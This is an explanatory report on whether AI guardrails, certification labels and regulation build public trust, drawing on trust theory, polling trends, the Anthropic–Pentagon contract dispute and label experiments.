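# Do Guardrails Build Public Trust in AI? The Evidence on Trust, Predictability and Safety Claims

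## What does it mean for a guardrail to build trust?

A guardrail is a measure meant to keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system within set limits, such as training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, or a law that forbids a certain use. Companies and governments often justify guardrails by saying that they make people trust AI. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, for example, Microsoft promises to keep "strengthening safeguards, and expanding the practical tools needed to earn and sustain trust". It also calls trust a "key adoption enabler", meaning that people who trust AI will use it.

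Governments make the same argument. In her *Opening Speech* at the International Scientific Exchange for AI Safety (2026), Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said that the country's testing schemes and guidance should "support adoption by increasing confidence". In its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance (testing and certifying AI systems), quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), the British government reasons that assurance offers ways to measure and communicate how trustworthy a system is, that this can raise confidence, and that confidence supports adoption and growth.

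The claim that guardrails build public trust in AI depends on two others, that guardrails make AI systems behave more predictably and that what developers say about safety is true. "Trust" can also mean several different things. Microsoft wants customers to use AI "with justified confidence", and the same document lists "misplaced trust in AI outputs" among the risks of chatbots. So a rise in trust is good only if the systems deserve it.

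### Four kinds of guardrail

Developers build some guardrails into the model itself, the trained program that produces a chatbot's answers. If a teenager asks how to get into the neighbours' wifi, for example, the model politely refuses without a separate program blocking the request, because its training rewarded such refusals.

Filters sit outside the model and check its inputs or outputs. For example, if someone uploads a classmate's photo to an image generator and asks for a nude, a classifier (a program that sorts content into allowed and forbidden) can block the request before the generator runs. Microsoft also uses classifiers against prompt injection, text that an attacker plants to override a system's instructions.

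Notices to users are the easiest kind of guardrail to add. Examples include the line under a chat window warning that the chatbot can make mistakes and the label on an AI-made picture. A notice doesn't change the system, so it can only work if it affects the person who reads it.

The last kind of guardrail is a company or legal rule, such as a minimum age for opening an account. Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy is more elaborate. It requires techniques to stop chatbots behaving like people, and boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. A rule does little until somebody enforces it or turns it into a filter, a notice or training. Who sets the rule also matters, because a company can change its own policy. Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, told CIVICUS, in *AI Governance* (2026), that without legal requirements safeguards depend largely on each company's policies.

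Real products layer these kinds of guardrails, and some measures fall between the kinds. A system prompt, for instance, is a set of standing instructions that the operator puts in front of every conversation. The layers are hard for users to tell apart, since a refusal the model learned can read exactly like one a filter inserted. A person who comes to trust a chatbot because it refused a request may therefore have little idea which layer they are trusting.

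### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Vulnerability is central to this definition because someone with nothing to lose doesn't need to trust.

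People can therefore cooperate without trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who works smoothly with a colleague they distrust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Some guardrails work the same way. A shopkeeper might let a chatbot answer customers without trusting it, only because the supplier's contract covers every loss. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, staff can predict the reaction, so they keep bad news to themselves.

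The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 2002 lecture, available on a University of Cambridge site, that people need trust because guarantees are never complete, and that they can do without it where they have proof. She added that elaborate measures against betrayal must ultimately rest on trust. A guardrail that users cannot inspect therefore moves at least some of their trust from the model to whoever built the guardrail or vouches for it.

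In the 1995 model, trust depends partly on temperament, since some people trust more readily than others, and partly on three perceptions of the other party. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. One safeguard can raise one of these perceptions and lower another. If a chatbot declines to discuss a user's medication, the user may take the refusal as a sign of care or as evidence that the chatbot isn't very useful. A user who thinks adults should decide for themselves what to read will not credit the company with integrity, however consistently it follows its rule.

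Mayer and colleagues were writing about people, and they limited their definition to a party that seems to act with a will of its own. Whether a chatbot qualifies is open to dispute. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus thinks it does not, because sincerity requires a difference between what a speaker believes and what the speaker says, and a chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense. On this view, people can't trust a chatbot as they would a witness, only as a shopper trusts a website that shows an item as out of stock. If Magnus is right, only the company can have benevolence and integrity, and a researcher who asks about "trust in AI" without specifying the model or its maker leaves each respondent to choose which one to rate.

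Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a system or organisation deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. All three perceptions in the 1995 model can be mistaken.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with an intention in between. (Their "attitude" is not quite the same as the earlier "willingness", but both are states of mind that come before any action.) They argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance. Trust is calibrated when it is high where a system is reliable and low where it is not. People can trust a system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See also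 considered how precisely trust matches a system's abilities, since a person may trust a machine about the right amount on average and still fail to notice which of its functions are weak.

O'Neill argued in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* (2013) that the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", and that simply seeking more trust is not an intelligent aim. Her example was the savers who placed too much trust in the fraudster Bernard Madoff. By this standard, a guardrail does harm if it leads people to trust a dangerous system, and an honest warning that drives them away does good, although the guardrail would score better in a poll of public trust.

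### From safeguard to reliance

To build the kind of trust O'Neill recommends, a guardrail must first change how the system behaves, as when a health chatbot stops stating medicine doses for children and sends parents to a pharmacist instead. Someone must then check the change, and people must hear about the check, believe what they hear, and rely on the system accordingly. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold.

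- The behaviour may not change. Parents who word the question differently still get a number, an outside tester finds this out and publishes it, and parents who read the result stay away. Trust does not rise, and it shouldn't.
- The safeguard may work but go unchecked, so that parents have only the maker's word. From outside, a real improvement looks the same as a patch. Magnus makes this point about chatbots that stop giving a notorious answer: perhaps the system has improved in general, or perhaps its engineers have only steered it around that one pitfall.
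- A good check may never reach the public. The tester's findings fill ninety pages of tables, and no parent opens them.
- Parents may hear and not believe. They remember the company's last broken promise, or they wonder who paid the tester. Singapore's plan to accredit outside testers addresses this doubt; Teo explained that organisations deploying AI naturally ask whom they can trust as a tester.
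- Parents may believe the news and then rely on the chatbot in the wrong places. Because it is so careful about doses, they ask it about a rash, which nobody tested. Or they rely on it too little for reasons that have nothing to do with trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it, but don't have time to switch it on.

O'Neill worried most about accountability systems failing to reach the public. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she observed that these systems can both push institutions to behave better and give everyone else evidence for deciding whom to trust. A system can improve behavior without helping the public decide whom to trust, because the evidence comes in a form that non-experts cannot use. She pointed out that polls had shown trust falling over two or three decades of stricter accountability, and she was astonished at how little anyone had investigated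 why. This correlation doesn't prove that stricter accountability reduced trust, and she allowed that real malpractice explains some of the fall. But it casts doubt on the assumption that more checking must produce more trust.

Trust can also form without this chain. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that much trust in chatbots comes from fluent language, a friendly manner and ease of use, through mental shortcuts such as the halo effect, in which one pleasing trait makes people assume others. People could therefore trust a chatbot that nobody has made safe. Gulati and Oliver add that honest disclosure of limitations and error rates could lower trust by breaking an illusion of competence. They draw on earlier research and report no new measurements, so their argument doesn't establish how much of the trust in any given chatbot arises this way. If they are even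 partly right, a finding that people trust a chatbot is weak evidence that its guardrails contributed to that trust.

### How researchers measure trust

Trust is a state of mind, so most researchers measure it by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Other researchers ask a single question, ask whether people would be willing to use a system, or observe what people do. A common behavioural measure is the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI's answer after first giving a different one.

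The measures can disagree even when none is faulty. An office worker may use a chatbot daily because their employer requires it, yet truthfully tell a pollster that they don't trust it. Willingness to use a system also reflects its price and the lack of alternatives. Observed reliance depends on workload and people's confidence in their own judgement, which is why Scharowski and colleagues hold that studying behaviour alone does not really measure trust.

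A drop in reliance also doesn't show whether users have become better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, and users follow all of them. After a warning appears, they follow only 80. If the 20 they reject are the wrong ones, the warning has worked perfectly. If they reject 20 at random, then on average they reject 16 right ones and still follow 16 wrong ones. Reliance falls by the same amount in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to record whether each piece of advice was right.

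Questionnaires also have problems. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most popular one in 2000 for automated machinery, with seven statements expressing trust and five expressing distrust. They treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the distrust answers and average all twelve into a single score. Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this holds for AI. They had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, then examined which answers rose and fell together. A single scale fitted the answers poorly. The fit became acceptable only when they measured trust and distrust separately, as an earlier validation study on automation had also found.

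This matters for guardrails because a safeguard might calm people's suspicions without giving them any positive reason to depend on the system, and that would appear in an averaged score as a gain in trust. Part of the split may come from the form of the questions, however, because negatively worded statements tend to cluster simply because of their wording in questionnaires on all sorts of subjects. Few researchers would notice the difference, since only 6 per cent of papers on people's dealings with AI measured distrust, according to a review cited by Scharowski and colleagues. They also cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the wording of the questionnaires they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Researchers rarely test whether the altered version still measures the same thing.

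### What a study can establish

A survey records what people say at one moment. With a good sample it can describe a whole country, and if pollsters repeat it, it can show a trend, but not what caused it. If trust is higher in countries with stricter AI laws, the laws may have raised it, or people who already trusted their governments may have been more willing to accept strict laws.

Randomised experiments deal with that problem. Researchers randomly assign participants to see a chatbot with a safety label or the same chatbot without one. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so if their trust differs by more than chance can explain, the label must have caused the difference. The experiment shows the effect of that label on those participants, usually over a few minutes.

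A vignette is a short description of an imagined situation, such as a hospital that uses a certified AI system to read scans. Researchers often vary the details at random, which makes the study a true experiment, but it measures only what people say they would feel or do. Participants have nothing at stake, which is a weakness if trust means accepting vulnerability. Mayer and colleagues cite earlier psychologists who held that studying trust properly requires meaningful stakes and participants who know the risk. The questionnaire study has the same weakness, because its 1,485 participants only watched the AI systems.

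Experimenters often report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average:

*d* = (average with the safeguard − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people who see a label rate their trust at 4.9 on average on a seven-point scale, people who don't see it rate theirs at 4.2, and the standard deviation is 1.4. The difference is half a standard deviation, so *d* is 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the label group will give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if the label had no effect. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

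A statistically significant effect can be small. Significance means only that chance alone would seldom produce a difference so large. With ten thousand participants, a *d* of 0.05 can be significant, although at that size the 64 in 100 would fall to about 51. The value of *d* also doesn't depend on whether the trust was deserved. A label that raises trust by half a standard deviation has the same *d* whether the system is safe or dangerous, so an experiment on calibrated trust has to vary the quality of the system as well as the label.

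## Has public trust risen as safeguards have spread?

Public trust in AI has mostly not risen as safeguards have spread. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies have added filters to their chatbots and published safety policies, and in 2024 the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act. In polls that repeated the same question over these years, trust has usually fallen or stayed about the same. Large majorities meanwhile say they want more guardrails. Neither the decline in trust nor the demand for guardrails shows whether guardrails raise trust.

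### Levels and trends

Americans have little trust in the people who make AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 74 per cent of adults had "not so much" trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, and 24 per cent had some or a lot. YouGov asked a different question in November and December 2025, when it surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used (Anthropic, 2026). In Britain, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five people said they weren't fans of the AI giants.

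These figures don't show a trend, which would require asking the same question at least twice. Someone can have some trust in a company's leaders and still not want them to decide how the technology develops. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) note in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* that existing measures differ in what they count as trust. Their survey of 934 people separated three kinds of trust (instrumental, relational and transparency-grounded), and a single poll question may pick up one and miss the others.

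A few pollsters have repeated the same questions in different years. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study partly funded by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, compares answers from 17 countries in 2022 and 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) repeats two questions from August 2024 in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) continues a yearly series on businesses.

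| Share of people who... | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| are willing to rely on AI systems, 17 countries (Gillespie and colleagues) | 52% (2022) | 43% (2024) |
| see AI systems as trustworthy, 17 countries (Gillespie and colleagues) | 63% (2022) | 56% (2024) |
| have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 59% (Aug 2024) | 59% (Feb 2026) |
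| have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | 62% (Aug 2024) | 67% (Feb 2026) |
| trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, US (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

The Gallup series is the least discouraging. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose for two years before slipping in 2026, and it remains above its 2023 and 2024 levels. The 17-country comparison may not measure trust in the same technology over time, because its first survey took place just before ChatGPT's release. Respondents in 2022 may have taken "AI systems" to mean a satnav or film recommendations, while those in 2024 probably thought of a chatbot.

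The decline is also not universal. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows large increases in favourable opinion in Indonesia between 2024 and 2025, and marked falls in trust in some other countries.

Demand for guardrails is much higher than trust and varies less from poll to poll. Quinnipiac found that 91 per cent of Americans thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74 per cent thought it "very" important. In the same poll, 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That figure is more informative because the question named a trade-off. Fathom (2026), in *AI Governance: What Americans Really Want*, also included trade-offs in its questions, and support for verification barely changed. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll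 of 1,690 adults in which 89 per cent wanted companies to disclose their safety-test results, and the same share wanted outsiders to review the most powerful systems before release.

People also want guardrails specific to the setting in which AI is used. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June. Respondents were generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks, but largely didn't want it to work without human oversight, and 60 per cent were uncomfortable with its use in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment.

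### What goes with trust in 47 countries

The full Melbourne and KPMG study is the largest international survey of public trust in AI. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries answered its online questionnaire in their own languages. Gillespie and colleagues defined trust much as Mayer and colleagues had, and asked respondents whether they would rely on an AI system's output or share information with it.

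Only 46 per cent of people were willing to trust AI, yet 66 per cent used it regularly. More people believed that AI systems work (65 per cent) than that they are safe, secure and ethically sound (52 per cent), which may explain why so many use a technology they don't trust. In advanced economies, 39 per cent were willing to trust AI, compared with 57 per cent in emerging ones. By country, the figure ranged from 25 per cent in Finland to 79 per cent in Nigeria.

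Gillespie and colleagues then looked for whatever best predicts a person's trust. They used structural equation modelling, in which researchers draw a diagram of arrows between the things they have measured and estimate the strength of each arrow from the answers. Four arrows led to trust:

- institutional safeguards and confidence, 0.62
- expected benefits of AI, 0.23
- knowledge of AI, 0.11
- perceived risks of AI, −0.08

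Such numbers usually mean that a person who scores one standard deviation higher on the institutional factor scores 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust, if the other three factors are equal. Together the predictors account for 79 per cent of the variation in trust. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that institutional factors are the strongest drivers of trust. This is probably the best survey evidence that safeguards matter to trust, so it is worth examining closely what the institutional factor measures.

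The institutional factor combines the belief that current laws and rules are enough to make AI use safe with confidence that governments, technology companies and other bodies will develop and use AI in the public's best interests. But confidence that Google will use AI in the public interest is very close to trust in AI, so a respondent who reports both has arguably answered the same question twice. Because the model merges beliefs about safeguards with confidence in institutions, its 0.62 doesn't show how much each contributes.

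The part about safeguards also records opinions of the law. Some 83 per cent of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, yet 43 per cent thought the existing ones adequate. At least a quarter of respondents therefore considered the laws adequate without knowing of any. Their answer looks more like a general feeling that somebody is dealing with the matter than a response to any actual guardrail.

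The researchers also chose in advance to model opinions of safeguards as affecting trust, but the influence could run the other way. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year without mishap may trust it and therefore conclude that the rules must be good enough. A trusting temperament could also produce both the trust and the favorable opinion of the safeguards. Surveying each person only once can't separate these possibilities, and a model with the direction reversed might fit the answers about as well.

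In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, trust fell while the average rating of the law's adequacy did not change, so a general loss of faith in the rules probably didn't cause the fall. Even if believing the law is adequate does raise trust, the model doesn't show that passing a law would. It compares people who hold different beliefs, rather than following the same people before and after a law passes, and a law that nobody hears of wouldn't change anyone's beliefs. Randomised experiments are better suited to measuring a law's effect on trust.

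Gillespie and colleagues also asked people directly whether various assurances would make them more willing to trust an AI system. On average, 83 per cent agreed, ranging from 74 per cent for assurance by an independent third party to 86 per cent for a right to opt out of having one's data used. Agreeing commits a respondent to nothing, though, and few people seem likely to say that they'd trust a system less if somebody monitored its accuracy. In the 17 countries, the share who said assurances would help rose from 72 to 80 per cent over the two years in which trust fell. People may be right about what would increase their trust, but we can't tell from these figures.

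### Why people who want guardrails may not come to trust AI

People who want AI guardrails could be asking for protection from companies they expect to go on distrusting. Similarly, a parent who asks the council for speed cameras outside a school doesn't trust the drivers. Once the cameras are up, the parent may let a child walk to school alone without trusting the drivers any more than before.

There is some evidence that trust is linked to support for regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing AI development or banning some systems, while people who trusted the government more favoured regulation. But in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed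 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government predicted whether a respondent thought AI needed regulation. The results may differ because the surveys asked different questions, since a person who trusts OpenAI can agree that AI "requires regulation" and still oppose a ban.

Lundgren and Tallberg's national results, compared with the Melbourne figures, also show no consistent link between trust in AI and support for regulation. In China, where over 60 per cent of people are willing to trust AI, support for regulation is among the highest of the seven countries. It is about as high in Britain and the United States, where fewer than half are willing to trust AI, and among the lowest in India, where trust is very high. Heavy users in Anthropic's survey were more trusting of every institution on the list, including AI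 companies, yet 74 per cent of them wanted government involvement, compared with 71 per cent of the public. If people who trust AI companies want guardrails about as much as people who don't, demand for guardrails is weak evidence of what would lead people to trust those companies.

People who asked for guardrails may also be disappointed by the ones they get, because the word covers many different measures. One of Quinnipiac's 91 per cent may have been thinking of deepfakes and another of losing their job, and a law on biological weapons would satisfy neither. It also matters who writes the guardrails. When Verasight asked about the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43 per cent of respondents said they were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent said they were mainly designed to protect the public.

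### Why falling trust doesn't show that guardrails fail

Trust might have fallen further without the guardrails. Nobody can observe that alternative, and several other changes over the same years could have lowered trust by themselves.

The share of American adults using chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, according to Ground News's (2026) summary of Pew's report. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people who use AI more also see more of its mistakes and rely on it more cautiously. If they are right, some of the decline in trust comes from people who had trusted AI too much because of its reputation and now judge it more accurately.

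Wider use also changes who the users are. Suppose 30 people in a town of 100 use chatbots, and 24 of them trust the answers. Later another 20 people start because their employers tell them to, and only 8 of them trust the answers. The share of users who trust chatbots has dropped from 80 to 64 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. This selection effect distorts polls of users, but it can't explain a fall in trust in a representative sample of all adults. Comparisons between countries have a different selection problem, because governments may legislate soonest where the public is already most alarmed.

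More use also means more incidents. If safeguards halve the rate of harmful answers while the number of conversations triples, the total still rises by half, and newspapers report the incidents rather than the rate. News can also affect the results of a single poll. Quinnipiac's September survey, for example, followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents.

Some of the distrust concerns matters that safety guardrails don't address, above all jobs. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) links young people's growing concern to the fear that AI will take work away. The Gallup results fit this. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30 to 20 per cent in a year, a much steeper drop than in the country as a whole. Over the same year, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent.

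Party politics also affects the answers. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a partisan reversal that accompanied the fall in confidence that the US government can regulate AI. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so at least part of the change probably reflects opinions of the president. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the public's negative view of AI to a distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades. He has an interest in this explanation, since he offered it as an alternative to the charge that warnings from AI leaders like himself had frightened people. It is still plausible, and if it is true, guardrails on AI systems alone were never likely to raise trust by much.

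### Whom people would trust to oversee AI

Americans are much more certain that AI should be overseen than they are about who should oversee it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, conducted in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, an American research organisation. Of those surveyed, 78 per cent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher on a scale up to 10, and 48 per cent rated it 10. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other single answer.

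Sargent and colleagues treat that answer as having no opinion. It could equally come from someone who firmly distrusts every institution on the list, and distrust would need a different remedy from indecision. Partnerships, either between several countries or between government and industry, were the most popular choices, ahead of private firms and the US government alone. People who rated monitoring as more important were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership. However, the question asked who should "manage and operate" AI, and a person who wants engineers to do that might still want a regulator to inspect their work.

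Lundgren and Tallberg addressed the question of oversight more directly with a conjoint experiment. Each respondent saw pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and picked the better one in each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Because the researchers varied these features independently, they could work out how much each one affected the choice.

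Safety influenced people's choices most. Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over proposals that put innovation first, which means people chose them roughly 56 times in 100 against 44. Government control and international rules each had an advantage of only about 3 points. Preferences also varied by country. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between firms and government. Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules, and Americans were indifferent between the two. The experiment shows that these features cause people to prefer one proposal to another, but the researchers didn't ask whether people would trust AI more under the proposal they picked.

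Other polls suggest that independence matters a great deal. In Anthropic's survey, 43 per cent trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government, 20 per cent for international bodies and 15 per cent for AI companies. The low score for international bodies seems at odds with the popularity of multinational partnerships in the RAND survey. Part of the gap must come from the format, since people can choose the best option on a list without trusting it. Similarly, many Americans apparently distrust the federal government on AI but still prefer it to AI companies. Two-thirds of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, but when Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49 per cent chose the government and 16 per cent the companies.

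### What happened when a company publicly kept a safeguard

Polls about hypothetical proposals don't show how people behave when a real company keeps to a limit and loses money as a result. The best-documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded broader military access to Claude. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Anthropic refused to drop two conditions, that the military not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It lost a $200 million contract that Friday, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement with the department the same day.

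Consumers reacted within a day, according to estimates from the app-data firm Sensor Tower published in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude's American downloads rose by 37 per cent on Friday 27 February and by another 51 per cent on Saturday, when it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often that Saturday as the day before. On 2 March Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

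It would be easy to conclude that keeping a safeguard wins trust, but a good deal else was going on:

- Claude was already rising. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th on 28 January, and it had climbed most of the way to the top by 22 February. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* dates its move into the top ten to its Super Bowl advertisements, before the dispute came to a head.
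- Google's Gemini, which had no part in the quarrel, also gained downloads at an unusual rate.
- The losses at ChatGPT were small beside its size. Its daily American users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday, but were only 2 per cent down on the previous week. Its mobile audience was about 60 times Claude's.
- OpenAI hadn't plainly abandoned the safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, as Computing's *Claude tops App Store as Pentagon deal reshapes AI rivalry* reported.

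The last of these matters most for trust. Both companies claimed to have kept similar limits, and few users could have compared the contracts. Users may have been responding to Anthropic's public stand against the government, especially after President Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company", as quoted in Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). But a Harris poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported in May is evidence against a purely partisan explanation. Anthropic's reputation differed by only 1 point between Republicans and Democrats, while OpenAI's gap had grown from 1 point in 2024 to 12. The disputed limits also governed military use of Claude, so they gave no extra protection to a person who downloaded it to plan a holiday.

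Opinion polls from those weeks have no earlier results to compare with. Change Research questioned 1,541 registered voters between 8 and 12 March, and nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, reports that 67 per cent of 1,976 adults surveyed said companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even when the government disagrees. That approval didn't obviously extend to AI in general. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March and reported by Fortune (2026), 26 per cent had a positive view of AI and 46 per cent a negative one. It also didn't settle whether people trust Anthropic's judgement about safety. When Verasight asked in June whether people would sooner trust the US government or Anthropic to determine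 whether a model was safe, 30 per cent chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic, and 56 per cent didn't feel they knew enough to say.

It is unclear how long such a reaction lasts, but research on other industries gives some idea. *Consuming Values*, a 2026 study of companies' social stances, found that customers' spending changed according to how much they agreed with the stance, and that the effect shrank by about half within ten months. If AI users behave like other shoppers, a company that publicly keeps a safeguard attracts the people who already wanted it and may put off the rest.

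There seems to be no controlled study of the Anthropic dispute, and no comparable before-and-after record for a company that openly broke a safety promise. A survey of the same people, with the same trust questions in January and April, would have been far more useful than download counts, since people can download an app out of trust, in protest or because it is in the news and they are curious.

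## Do certificates, company principles and regulation make people trust an AI system more?

People usually say they trust an AI system more after learning that it is certified, at least if they trust the certifier and haven't used the system yet. A company's own principles seem to raise trust less. The evidence on regulation is limited, though one experiment suggests that a notice of legal compliance reassures customers who worry about AI.

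Most of the experiments used vignettes about products that don't exist, so they measure what people say they would do.

### Labels on imaginary products

A certification label shows that an organization has assessed an AI system against a standard, much like the organic label on a box of eggs. Labels are meant for people who would never read the audit behind them, so they could remove one obstacle to the public relying on a safeguard.

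The most detailed evidence comes from three experiments by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*. They invented a program called MyJob, which uses an application form and a CV to decide whether a candidate gets an interview. In the first experiment, 128 volunteers imagined applying to a company that used it. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw a "trustworthy AI" label and an explanation of what it meant. Everyone then rated MyJob on seven-point scales for competence and for goodwill and integrity, which are close to the three perceptions in the 1995 model of trust. They also said whether they would use systems like it.

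The second experiment, with 232 people, added a more detailed label that listed the European Commission expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The third used the detailed label with 846 people, nearly all living in Britain, chosen to match the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Half judged systems with serious consequences (MyJob and a university admissions program), and the other half judged programs that recommend music and television series.

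| Average gain over no label (points) | Experiment 1, simple label | Experiment 2, simple label | Experiment 2, detailed label | Experiment 3, detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.95 | 2.06 | 2.63 | 0.79 |
| Goodwill and integrity | 0.84 | 1.53 | 1.97 | 0.94 |
| Intention to use | 1.10 | 2.21 | 2.46 | 0.64 |

Every gain is larger than chance would explain, but the sizes vary a great deal. The simple label's gain for MyJob was about twice as large in the second experiment as in the first. It is unclear why, since the researchers used the same scenario and again recruited through social media and direct messages. They also excluded nearly a quarter of the first experiment's original volunteers for agreeing with the statement "I have never used a smartphone", which was included to catch people who weren't reading.

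The third experiment deserves the most weight because it was the largest and its sample was the most like the general public. The label raised perceived competence by a *d* of about 0.66 and the intention to use the system by about 0.43. Those are respectable effects, but the label only moved the average intention to use from mild reluctance, at 3.40 out of 7, to 4.04, almost exactly the neutral point.

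The label raised ratings of goodwill and integrity at least as much as ratings of competence, which is odd. One of the statements people rated was that MyJob cares about their well-being. A certificate gives people little reason to believe that about a program, and if Magnus is right that chatbots have no beliefs, a recruitment program presumably doesn't care about anyone either. Perhaps the label produced a halo effect, or perhaps people who had just read that experts approved of MyJob were more willing to agree with anything positive about it. Either way, some of the measured gain in trust is probably general approval. The question about future use is awkward too, because job applicants don't choose their employer's software.

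In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested an existing label, the Digital Trust Label. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, awards it to digital services that pass an audit against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers asked 302 Swiss adults to pick one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). Participants rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and rated the same systems again as if each had earned it.

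Average trust rose by 9.1 points for the high-stakes systems, from 49 to 58, and by 6.6 points for the low-stakes ones, from 67 to 73. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 points for the high-stakes ones and 4.6 points for the low-stakes ones. The evidence for these increases is weaker than in *Beyond Black Boxes*. The study had no control group that rated the systems twice without hearing about a label, so we cannot tell how much the ratings would have changed anyway. Between the two ratings, the researchers also asked whether a label would make people more likely to accept an AI's decision. About 71 per cent said yes, and they may then have felt obliged to give higher ratings the second time.

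Scharowski and colleagues call the effects for high-stakes systems medium-sized. Their largest figure, 0.51, matches the average rise in trust divided by the spread of people's changes in rating. Dividing by the spread of the ratings themselves, as for the *d* of two separate groups, gives an effect of about 0.3, which is small. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, although the researchers state that they designed and analysed the study independently of it.

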